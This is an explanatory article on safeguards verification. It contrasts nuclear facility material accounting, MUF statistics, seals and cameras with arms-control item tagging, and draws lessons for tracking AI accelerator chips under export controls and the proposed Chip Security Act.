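# Facility-Level Accounting and Item-Level Tagging in Safeguards, from Nuclear Material to AI Accelerators

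## What do facility accounting and item tagging each try to prove?

Safeguards let an outside body check that the holder of controlled material or equipment has not diverted it to a forbidden use. The best-known example is nuclear. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that their uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful activities. Some treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, allowed inspections of missiles and other weapons. In the 2020s researchers began to ask whether similar checks could cover the specialized chips used to train and run AI models.

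Inspectors can check a stock of controlled items in two ways. They can keep an account for each facility and check that the stock on site matches it. Or they can give every item its own identifier and treat any item without a valid one as a violation. Nuclear safeguards rely mainly on facility accounts. Arms-control researchers developed tagging for missiles, tanks and other weapons that move around and are hard to count.

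Neither approach yields certainty. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) promises "credible assurances" and rules out absolute ones. It relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from cheating.

### Diversion and undeclared stock

Diversion occurs when an owner takes machines or material for a forbidden use from the stock that inspectors already know about. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, a state diverts material if it removes it for weapons or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to show where the material went.

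The owner can also leave the known stock alone and keep a second one that never entered the accounts, such as plutonium from a secret plant or missiles in an undeclared warehouse. The IAEA treats detecting diversion and detecting undeclared material as separate objectives. It adds an intermediate case, undeclared production at a declared site. For example, an operator might secretly irradiate uranium targets in a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium.

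These forms of cheating leave different evidence. Diversion creates a mismatch between the records and what is on site, which inspectors with access to both can look for. They can't find an undeclared stock this way because no record of it exists. Safeguards staff therefore ask whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is there, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out.

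*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's early safeguards system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. In 1993 the agency began a reform to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens what states must declare and makes it politically easier to inspect a suspect site.

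The search for undeclared sites still works differently from the audit of declared ones. It starts with the IAEA's own analysis and tips from national intelligence agencies, and inspectors visit once they have a suspect location. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system, which is encouraging, but that count would not include a secret program that was never detected.

### A claim about places and a claim about items

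Facility accounting tries to prove that what entered a place, less what properly left, is still there. To test this, the IAEA defines a material balance area, which is a plant or part of a plant where the operator can determine every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the quantity inside. The book inventory is the amount that should be present according to the records, and the physical inventory is the amount that operators and inspectors find by measuring or counting. Book inventory minus physical inventory is the material unaccounted for, or MUF.

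Some MUF is normal for loose material such as powder or liquid, because no measurement is exact. For countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation, even if the cause turns out to be a clerical mistake. In its simplest form, the claim concerns only the number of items, so if a site should hold 40 identical machines and does hold 40, the account balances whichever 40 they are.

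Item tagging tries to prove that every item anyone sees, anywhere, is a permitted one. Fetter and Garwin's 1989 paper *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* proposed issuing exactly as many tags as a treaty allows weapons and attaching one to each permitted weapon. This turns a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged items. An inspector who finds one missile without a valid tag then has evidence of a violation, without needing to know how many missiles the other side owns.

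A tag here is a mark or device that identifies one item and is hard to copy or move to another item. It needs both properties because an owner could otherwise put counterfeit tags on weapons above the limit, or move genuine tags to whichever weapons the inspectors were about to see.

A tag lets inspectors recognize a particular machine wherever they find it, while a seal shows whether someone has opened a container or enclosure. If the seal and walls of a storeroom are intact, inspectors can rely on what they verified inside at their last visit. A seal also needs its own identity, because otherwise an owner could break it and fit a new one. The IAEA therefore gives each of its non-electronic seals a unique number and unique patterns or markings on the body.

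Tags keep hidden weapons from mixing with declared ones, although, as Fetter and Garwin acknowledged, they do not reveal a hidden stockpile. An owner with untagged missiles cannot send them to any depot or repair shop that inspectors visit without risking detection, so it needs a second, covert system for storing, testing and maintaining them. Facility accounting constrains an undeclared stock less, because a machine from that stock can replace one missing from a declared site and the total will still match the declaration.

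### Counted, listed, authenticated

How much an inspector knows about an item depends on how the inspector checked it. An item is *counted* when the inspector has seen an object of the right kind and added it to a total. It is *listed* when the inspector has also read an identifier, a number or feature that distinguishes this object from others, and found it in the declared records. It is *authenticated* when the inspector has tested that the identifier is genuine and belongs to this object. A serial number on a sticker is enough to list an item but not to authenticate it, because anyone with a printer can copy the sticker.

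Suppose a company is allowed to own 100 identical machines and declares 60 at a northern site and 40 at a southern one. Inspectors count 60 in the north on Monday and 40 in the south on Thursday, so the declaration looks correct. Below are five things the company might still have done, with what inspectors would discover at each level of knowledge.

| What the company did | Count only | Numbers checked against a list | Identifiers authenticated |
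|---|---|---|---|
| Sold ten southern machines and left the racks empty | Found | Found | Found |
| Sold ten southern machines and trucked ten northern ones south after Monday | Missed | Found | Found |
| Did the same, and put the sold machines' numbers on the ten it moved | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Sold ten southern machines and put dummies with copied labels in the racks | Missed, unless inspectors test the machines | Missed, unless inspectors test the machines | Found |
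| Bought ten extra machines and kept them in a building that nobody inspects | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A count is quick and exposes the crudest theft, where the inspectors find 30 machines in the south but the books show 40. It fails if the company trucks ten machines south between visits, because the inspectors then count those ten twice. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing items from another facility for the length of an inspection and replacing missing items with dummies. Inspectors could defeat the borrowing by visiting both sites at once, but Fetter and Garwin objected that for a large weapons force, simultaneous visits would be extremely intrusive and require a great many inspectors. Without simultaneous visits or tags, an inspector might find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December, and still not know whether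 the total had ever exceeded the limit.

With item tagging, each machine has a number, 1 to 60 in the north and 61 to 100 in the south, and the company gives the inspectors a roster declaring which numbers are at which site. On Thursday the inspectors expect to find 61 to 70 in the south but instead find 1 to 10, which they recorded in the north on Monday. They now know that the company borrowed machines from the north and that 61 to 70 are missing. A surplus machine numbered 117 would also stand out, because that number is not on the roster. Honest transfers are easier to follow too, since the company reports which numbers have changed site and the inspectors can look for those machines.

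All of this depends on each label staying on its own machine. If the company prints new stickers for 61 to 70 and puts them on the ten machines it has moved, the inspectors read 100 different numbers, all of them on the roster, while only 90 machines remain. Authentication prevents this as long as the company can neither copy nor transfer the tags. To find the uninspected building, inspectors still need another source of information, such as purchase records, satellite images or an informant.

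### Why governments want to locate AI chips

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centers or the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centers, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta. Hyperscalers buy accelerators from chip companies, and some also design their own, called in-house accelerators, for use in their data centers. A GPU may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a reseller and a customer in another country, while the company that designs an in-house accelerator may also hold it throughout.

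Export controls are the main reason governments want to know where accelerators are. The United States requires a license to send advanced accelerators, or servers that contain them, to China, on the ground that such computing power could strengthen a rival's military. These controls are difficult to enforce once the goods have left the country. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the responsible US agency has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, mapped routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including university purchases and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

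Another reason, for researchers, is that training a leading AI model takes large numbers of accelerators, which are physical objects that an authority can count. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk argued that a regulator must know who owns the chips before it can oversee the largest training runs. Baker's interest in nuclear verification came from applying the same idea to treaties between states.

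One smuggling case shows how little a label may prove. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, over servers that a Southeast Asian company had bought for about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped servers on to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas for auditors to inspect. Before a Commerce Department visit, according to the indictment, one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and put them on the replicas and their boxes. An inspector who only counted the servers or read their serial numbers could have missed the substitution.

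That defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

### Identifiers and on-chip governance features

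Such a case does not show that regulators need chips that report on themselves, because an identifier may be just a number etched on the package, which an inspector reads and compares with a list. The chip itself does not have to do anything. Some proposals do call for on-chip governance features, which are functions in a chip's hardware or firmware that serve a regulator's purpose, for instance by helping to establish where the chip is or by restricting how its owner can use it.

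The registry proposed in Asterisk needs only identifiers. Manufacturers already mark advanced AI chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, and fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make such chips when the essay appeared. The registry would pair each number with an owner, update the entry at every sale, and track damaged and retired chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* likewise treats a central registry as separate from a location feature, though regulators could combine the two.

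The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, would require a "chip security mechanism" for exported accelerators. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as such a mechanism. The Commerce Department could therefore meet the requirement by having people check accelerators against a list. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, and an owner who knows the date can move items beforehand, as the company with two sites did.

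Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. In November Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defense act. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", although serial-number inventories are an established and tested practice. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could implement the mandates.

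*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged inventory management tools less robust than location checks by "ping". In these checks, a chip answers signals from servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The assessment recommended pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET was concerned with exported chips that may change hands several times, which is where paper records are weakest.

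Even a ping depends on an authenticated identifier. The delay shows roughly where the answering chip is, but the regulator must still establish which chip answered. Otherwise, a chip in a permitted country could reply for one that smugglers have taken elsewhere. Fetter and Garwin foresaw the same trick with missiles, where a cheater might reroute an inspector's signal to a valid tag at another location.

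## How does a material balance detect missing nuclear material?

A material balance compares the stock an operator measures with the book inventory. Since matter does not vanish, a shortfall means either that some material left unrecorded or that a measurement was wrong. At plants that handle large amounts of plutonium as powder or liquid, inspectors often can't tell which, even when the shortfall would be enough for several bombs.

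### The accounting cycle

The IAEA first draws the boundaries of each material balance area, in consultation with the state and using the state's declared plant design. How large an area should be depends on how accurately the operator can close its balance. Boundaries that follow walls and other barriers are useful because the barriers help show that no material bypassed the measurements. A fuel factory might have one area for loose powder and another for finished fuel assemblies, so that measurement errors in the powder do not make the count of assemblies less certain.

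The IAEA then chooses key measurement points, where the material is in a measurable form. These include an area's inputs, outputs and stores. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, an important one is the accountancy tank, which holds the dissolved fuel. Until the fuel is dissolved, its plutonium content can only be estimated.

During the year the operator records every change in the inventory in a ledger, batch by batch. A batch is a portion of material described by a single set of measurements. Receipts and plutonium formed inside a reactor increase the inventory, while shipments, measured waste and radioactive decay reduce it. The state reports these changes to the IAEA, which keeps a parallel set of accounts.

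The operator usually takes a physical inventory once a year, cleaning out the equipment and measuring or counting everything in the area. This takes about a week at a large plant (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). Some material always stays behind in pipes, filters and corners. The IAEA calls this hold-up and requires operators to declare it, although they mostly have to estimate it from models of the equipment.

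Inspectors come during the inventory or soon after it. They compare the operator's list of items with the ledger and the state's reports, then weigh, scan or take samples from a random selection of the items. They are looking for containers that are nearly empty, missing part of their contents, or missing only a little. Once verified, the closing inventory becomes the opening inventory of the next period.

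Material also moves between areas, and an operator could record a shipment that never arrived anywhere. The IAEA therefore matches each shipment with a receipt in another area or country. Twice a year it sends states the results and asks about any entries it could not match. The amounts may differ even when the shipment is genuine. If the shipper declares 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the accounts must show a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg.

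An operator that removes material can hide the loss in two ways. It can keep truthful records and let the loss appear as material unaccounted for (MUF), hoping that inspectors will blame measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". Or it can falsify the records, for instance by listing a half-empty drum as full. The balance then shows no loss, and inspectors will discover it only if they measure that drum themselves. The IAEA therefore tests both the size of the MUF and the differences between the operator's measurements and its own.

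### Material unaccounted for and its error

The calculation itself is simple:

MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, and ships or discards 7,950 kg, so its book inventory is 550 kg. If the operator finds only 530 kg, the MUF is 20 kg. A negative MUF is an apparent gain.

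Whether 20 kg is alarming depends on how good the measurements are. Each of the four terms has an error, and if those errors are independent, the standard deviation of the MUF, written σ(MUF), follows from

σ(MUF)² = σ(opening)² + σ(increases)² + σ(decreases)² + σ(closing)²

Measurement errors add up even where the amounts are subtracted, so a plant with a large flow can have a large σ(MUF) even if it holds little material at any moment.

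Some errors are random and shrink when the operator averages repeated measurements. Others are systematic, such as when a scale reads 0.5% too high every time, and averaging doesn't reduce them.

In the 1970s the IAEA used operating experience to set the error it expects when a plant closes its material balance. The standard deviation, as a share of the material, is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. It is 4% for stores of scrap and 25% for stores of waste, where the material is mixed with other things and hard to measure.

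To evaluate material unaccounted for (MUF), the IAEA asks whether measurement error could plausibly produce a figure that large if nothing were missing. It typically sets the threshold at two or three standard deviations from zero, depending on how many false alarms it will accept.

### How much, and how soon

Inspectors hope to detect the loss of a significant quantity, the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. These figures allow for material that a bomb maker would lose during processing, so they differ from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

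Timing also matters, because a warning is of little use once a state has built a bomb. In 1980 the IAEA explained that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. Current estimates of conversion time are 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

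Lyman lists the resulting timeliness goals as one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The IAEA may relax these goals in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. One month is longer than the estimated conversion time for plutonium metal. The IAEA (1985) acknowledged that the timeliness goals also reflect its available resources.

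An annual balance can't meet a one-month goal. Inspectors therefore also visit between inventories to verify what they can without a full clean-out.

### What a 1% error hides

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) quotes a calculation by Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. The plant's design capacity is 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. With a 1% measurement uncertainty, σ(MUF) is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

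The loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger still. For planning, the IAEA's 1985 booklet uses a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false-alarm probability below 5%. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors must ignore any MUF below a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations, which is 132 kg here. But if the true loss were exactly 132 kg, measurement error would push the MUF below the threshold half the time. For inspectors to detect the loss 95% of the time, it must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or 263 kg.

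The general formula is E = 3.29 × δ × A, where E is the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect, δ is the relative uncertainty and A is the amount that passes through between inventories. Lyman recounts that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied it to Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg. That corresponds to a flow of about 7,500 kg a year, slightly less than Johnson's figure.

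If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of an alarm at the end of the year at the plant with 8,000 kg is as follows.

| Plutonium actually missing | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | about 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | about 33 | 95% |

So the annual balance is almost useless for detecting the loss of a single bomb's worth of plutonium, about 8 kg. The alarm would sound 6% of the time if that much were missing and 5% of the time if none were.

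Accepting more false alarms helps only a little. If inspectors investigated every MUF above 80 kg, they would have a false alarm in about 16% of years, and the smallest loss they could detect with 95% probability would still be 212 kg. Better instruments would help more, but the plant would have to reduce its uncertainty from 1% to 0.03% to detect a loss of 8 kg reliably. Johnson said in 2006 that Rokkasho could not come close to the goal even with an uncertainty of 0.7% or 0.8%.

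Closing the balance more often is more promising. Only about 154 kg passes through the plant in a week, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg. If errors in measuring the stock inside the plant are small, inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. Miller also found that weekly balances would make the abrupt diversion of one significant quantity detectable. But if a physical inventory takes a week, the plant can't do one every week. It would have to use near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments estimate the material inside the equipment while the plant keeps running. Kuperman and colleagues report that one such system at Rokkasho had a total measurement uncertainty of 6%.

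Frequent balances are also weaker against slow theft. Someone who takes 8 kg over a year removes about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation. Inspectors can add up the weekly results. If the errors are purely random, they will partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the year will be about 11 kg, so the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 37 kg. If the errors are systematic, they do not cancel, and the total is as uncertain as the annual balance was.

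### Tokai and THORP

The calculation above assumes that the operator can reach the material to measure it. Access was the main problem at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, Japan, which made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operators noticed powder sticking to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which they handled it. With help from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, the operating company, PNC, built a system that measured the powder in place with an uncertainty of about 15%.

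By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium. Even if all of it was stuck in the equipment, a 15% error would be about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. It asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the powder directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, made the discrepancy public that year. The company then shut the plant, spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. Lyman, the source for this history, notes that this took more than two years after the disclosure, compared with the one-month goal. There is no evidence that anyone took plutonium from Tokai, but for years the IAEA could not use the accounts to rule it out.

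In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the older reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the estimated amount in the spent fuel it received. A few months later the government attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding. That left 59 kg, or about seven significant quantities. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the amounts in the waste and cladding so precisely.

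Hold-up also surprised the operators of a French plutonium fuel plant at Cadarache. When the plant closed in 2004, they expected to recover about 8 kg of plutonium from the gloveboxes, according to Kuperman and colleagues. Two weeks into the cleanup, the French Atomic Energy Commission had collected 22 kg and projected the total might reach 39 kg.

Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) had a real loss. A pipe carrying dissolved fuel to an accountancy tank broke, and the liquid collected on the floor of a heavily shielded cell. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* gives the safety regulator's final figures as 83,000 liters, containing 22,000 kg of uranium and around 160 kg of plutonium. An early estimate had put the plutonium at 190 kg. The operator learned of the leak on 20 April 2005, at least eight months after it began, according to Engineering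 X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. By then, the spill was 3.5 times the tank's capacity.

Accounting did find the leak. In March 2005 the plant's safeguards department noticed an abnormal difference between the amount shipped in and the amount the plant had measured. Several safety detectors were malfunctioning at the time. But 160 kg is 20 significant quantities, and Euratom, the European body responsible for safeguards there, had the same one-month detection goal as the IAEA. Nobody was trying to conceal the loss either, and a thief who could also alter the records would have been harder to catch.

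In 2001 the operator and Euratom described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said its accounting system was meant to provide overall balances and was not designed to track material closer to real time. Lyman concluded that the earlier claim had been a bluff.

### The critics and the IAEA's answer

Miller argued that the IAEA should treat its detection goals as a test of whether safeguards are effective, and that large plutonium plants fail that test. Lyman revisited the argument in 2005 and found little progress, since the expected uncertainty for reprocessing was still 1%. The figure is the same in the IAEA's 2022 glossary.

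Lyman also criticized how the agency had handled the gap. It had once set an "accountancy verification goal" for each plant, the smallest loss that accounting alone should detect there. The agency dropped the term from the criteria it issued in 1991. Some people saw this as an attempt to raise standards, but he suggested it could also hide how poor the capabilities were.

Kuperman and colleagues went further and advised against building or expanding such plants, especially in countries that might want weapons, until safeguards can meet their own goals. They noted that the accounting failures in Japan happened despite the country's apparent good faith, and they expected worse where the operator is hostile. They also objected to the IAEA's practice of reducing checks at declared plants once it concludes that a state has no undeclared ones. That practice assumes the agency can find every secret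 plant that might receive diverted material.

In a 1985 booklet that predates these criticisms, the IAEA describes the detection goals as guidelines for designing inspections and says that falling short of them does not mean safeguards have failed. An inspection designed to detect a diversion of more than one significant quantity can still detect a smaller one, "but with lower probability". According to the booklet, the agency could set the goal at one significant quantity or less for most bulk-handling plants of the time, so the problem was limited to a minority of them.

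The agency also argues that other measures supplement accounting. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls accounting the fundamental measure and treats containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, as important complements. In 2009, Johnson similarly concluded from her 80 kg figure that the IAEA needs additional measures at such a plant, many of which inspectors could carry out on random visits at short notice.

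The argument about lower detection probability is weak for the largest plants. For a loss of 8 kg at a plant like Rokkasho, the probability of detection is 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate. The risk of detection might still deter a state from taking 100 or 200 kg. For smaller diversions, the defense depends on the complementary measures. Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras and seals can't cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because of its tangle of pipes, valves and tanks.

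### When the material comes in countable items

These statistical problems do not arise at item facilities, such as most reactors and fuel stores, where the material stays in identifiable units that nobody opens. The MUF there should be zero, so even one missing fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) is an anomaly. Two spent assemblies from a common type of reactor hold about one significant quantity of plutonium. The 263 kg that a large reprocessing plant might lose before an alarm became likely is therefore about as much as 65 of these assemblies hold, and a simple count at a reactor would reveal a loss of that size.

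Uranium fuel pellets are solid objects that could in principle be counted, but the IAEA classes them as bulk material when there are many of them and nobody identifies each one. They go into the accounts by weight, which has a measurement error.

When material is held as items, the operator also doesn't have to measure all of it again each year. In its reports to the IAEA, a state gives each batch a code for the source of its figures. "Measured" means that the area holding the batch measured it, and "measured elsewhere" means that another area did. Two other codes cover batches that keep an earlier measurement. "Tagged" means that the same area measured the batch and reported the figure earlier. "Labelled" means that the figure came from another area and the present area has already reported it without measuring the batch again. Because these codes describe only the source of the figures,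 a "tagged" batch need not have a tag in the arms-control sense.

Suppose a store receives a sealed drum that the factory measured at 10 kg. The store reports it as "measured elsewhere" when it arrives and as "labelled" at the next inventory. That figure then appears in both the opening and the closing inventory, so any error in it cancels out of the MUF. But if someone removes 2 kg from the drum, the recorded figure remains 10 kg and the MUF remains zero. The account is exact only if the drum is the same one and nobody has opened it, neither of which the account itself can show.

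### The fuel rods at Millstone

The Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut lost two fuel rods in this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), not the IAEA, oversaw its accounts, but they worked on the same principle. An industry standard that the NRC endorsed made the fuel assembly the "basic unit of control", and each assembly had a serial number and a recorded location. *Spent Fuel Missing from Millstone Unit 1* (Travers, 2001) described to the NRC's commissioners how the rods came to be missing from those records.

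In 1972 workers took apart a fuel assembly with damaged rods for testing. One rod bent and would not go back in, and the workers replaced another with a new structural rod. They put the two leftover rods in a canister in the spent fuel pool and put the assembly back together without them. It was still one assembly, so a count of assemblies would have stayed correct. An item count is reliable only while the items stay whole, so when someone splits an item, its parts need their own entries.

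The standard did require operators to identify loose rods separately, and Millstone's staff tried to do so. They made inventory cards for the two rods in May 1979 but did not keep the cards up to date, and a 1980 revision of the pool map accidentally removed the rods' location. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2002) identifies the rods by number, as BKO136 and BPO406. These numbers did not help staff notice the loss, because the annual inventories started from records that no longer listed the rods, and nobody looked for them for twenty years.

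Engineers discovered the gap in 2000, when they reconciled all the records before the sale of the site. Investigators concluded that workers had probably mistaken the rods for neutron detectors of similar shape and cut them up in the fall of 1979. The pieces probably went to a low-level waste site between 1985 and 1992. The NRC found no evidence of theft. It proposed a penalty of $288,000, three times the usual amount, because the loss of such radioactive fuel from a power reactor was unprecedented.

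The two rods held about 40 grams of plutonium, or one two-hundredth of a significant quantity, so the IAEA's goals would not have required anyone to notice they were missing. Millstone is more useful as evidence of how long such an error can last. Travers acknowledged that government inspectors were unlikely to catch it. Their procedure required them to compare ten assemblies with the records and did not mention individual rods. After 1988 the NRC stopped routine inspections of reactor fuel accounts.

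Other plants had similar problems. According to GAO's *NRC Needs to Do More* (2005), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, Vermont Yankee and Humboldt Bay reported missing spent fuel in 2004, and several other plants had missing rods or fragments earlier. Some plants set aside containers for loose rods, but Nuclear Engineering International reported that the auditors found NRC inspectors often could not confirm that the rods were inside.

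## What do seals and cameras add to the accounts?

The books may say that a container holds two fuel rods or 10 kg of uranium, but an inspector cannot see inside it. Opening every container at every visit would take far too long, and some containers are almost impossible to reopen. Inspectors therefore measure or identify the contents once, seal the container, and check only the seal and the container when they return. If both are intact, the earlier measurement still holds and inspectors do not have to repeat it.

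Safeguards staff use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record showing that an item or stock is the one they verified earlier. The IAEA maintains it through containment (walls, containers and other structures that prevent undetected access) and surveillance (observation by inspectors, cameras and other recording devices).

Seals and cameras also help during an inventory. Inspectors who need several days to verify a plant can seal each storeroom as they finish it, so the operator can't move already-checked drums to the next room to be counted again. Inspectors can also seal material they have not yet measured, to "freeze" it until they can measure it.

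### One cask of spent fuel

Spent fuel sits in a cooling pool for years, and many operators then move it to dry storage in heavy shielded casks. At two assemblies per significant quantity, a cask that holds 32 assemblies would contain enough plutonium for about 16 bombs. Once workers close the lid, nobody can see or count the fuel, and the operator might have to bring the cask back to a pool to measure it again. Inspectors therefore have to do the difficult part of their work before the lid goes on.

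Procedures differ from site to site, but they follow a similar order. While the fuel is still under water, inspectors compare the assemblies with the operator's list and verify that they are spent fuel. One method detects the faint blue Cherenkov light that irradiated fuel gives off in water. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a partly autonomous robot that makes this check faster and reduces the staff's exposure to radiation. For a more detailed check, inspectors can use a tomography system, which builds an image of the assembly from its gamma rays and can reveal a single missing rod.

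Cameras film the pool while workers load the cask, and radiation detectors at a gateway can detect any irradiated fuel that leaves by another route. After workers fasten the lid, an inspector runs a wire or optical fiber through fittings on the lid and body and closes the loop with a seal. The inspector records the seal's number with the cask's number and contents.

The cask then goes into storage, where cameras take pictures at intervals shorter than the time needed to remove it. Some storage areas also have a laser curtain, which detects intrusions into a defined area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed these curtains at five facilities in four countries. Inspectors can also run a seal between the cask and something immovable. If that seal is intact, nobody has lifted the cask, and inspectors don't have to lift it to examine the underside.

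At the next inspection, inspectors count the casks, read the numbers, check the seals and review the camera record. They also examine the casks, because an intact seal on the lid proves little if someone has cut through the wall. The IAEA requires inspectors to examine the seal, its attachment and the container before they rely on any of them. In 2024, inspectors in Canada used a laser mapping system to verify dry storage casks. If everything is in order, the 32 assemblies stay in the accounts with the figures recorded at loading.

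Any mistake made that day also stays in the accounts. If the inspectors missed a dummy among the 32 assemblies, the accounts will list it as a real assembly for as long as the cask stays sealed.

### The seals and their identities

The main types of seal differ in how they carry their identity and where inspectors can check it.

| Type of seal | How inspectors recognize it | Where they check it | Reusable |
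|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use metal cap | Number and unique markings | IAEA headquarters | No |
| Single-use with fiber-optic loop | Number and unique pattern of light from the fibers | On site | No |
| Newer single-use seal (FVPS) | Number and unique markings | On site | No |
| Electronic | Cryptographic key | On site or remotely | Yes |

The metal cap is the IAEA's traditional seal. An inspector cuts it off, fits a new one, and takes the old one back to Vienna, where staff compare its markings with a record made before the seal went into use. The agency may learn of tampering only after the inspector has left the country. The Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS) is gradually replacing the metal cap so that inspectors can check for tampering while still at the site.

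One type of fiber-optic seal gets its identifying pattern when the inspector closes it. A blade inside cuts some of the fibers at random, and the uncut fibers show up as bright dots when the inspector shines light into the loop. The inspector photographs the dots and compares the photograph with a new one at the next visit.

Electronic seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop continuously and logs each opening and closing. When an operator has a legitimate reason to open a container, inspectors can compare the logged times with the operator's records. The newest model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025, and the IAEA has completed the design of a wireless version.

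Facility accounting already relies on identifiers, but they belong to containers and enclosures. A single seal can cover all 32 assemblies in a cask. The assemblies have their own serial numbers, but inspectors don't need to read them again while the cask stays closed. A weapons tag, by contrast, has to stay with an individual missile wherever the missile goes.

Putting many items under one seal saves work only if the container is rarely opened. Whenever an operator needs to take out an item, an inspector has to attend or the agency has to verify the contents again afterwards. Sealing therefore suits spent fuel, which may sit untouched for decades, better than equipment in use, such as server racks that technicians open for repairs.

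### Where remeasuring is hard

A broken seal on a drum of uranium powder is a minor problem because inspectors can weigh the drum and take a sample, but checking a closed cask after its seal breaks could require reopening it, which is expensive. Where material is difficult to verify again, the IAEA normally applies two containment and surveillance measures, such as a seal and a camera, so that inspectors can still rely on one if the other fails. In 2024–25 the agency approved such a dual system for a dry store in Brazil.

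Adding a second device can help a great deal if the two fail independently. The IAEA reports that its electronic seals, digital cameras and unattended instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time, meaning that fewer than 0.1% of uses had a system failure. Consider a store with 500 casks, each with one electronic seal that inspectors check four times a year. At a failure rate of 0.1%, two of those 2,000 checks would find a failed seal each year, and each failure could require inspectors to reopen a cask. If every cask also had a second device with the same failure rate, both devices on a cask would fail together about once every 500 years.

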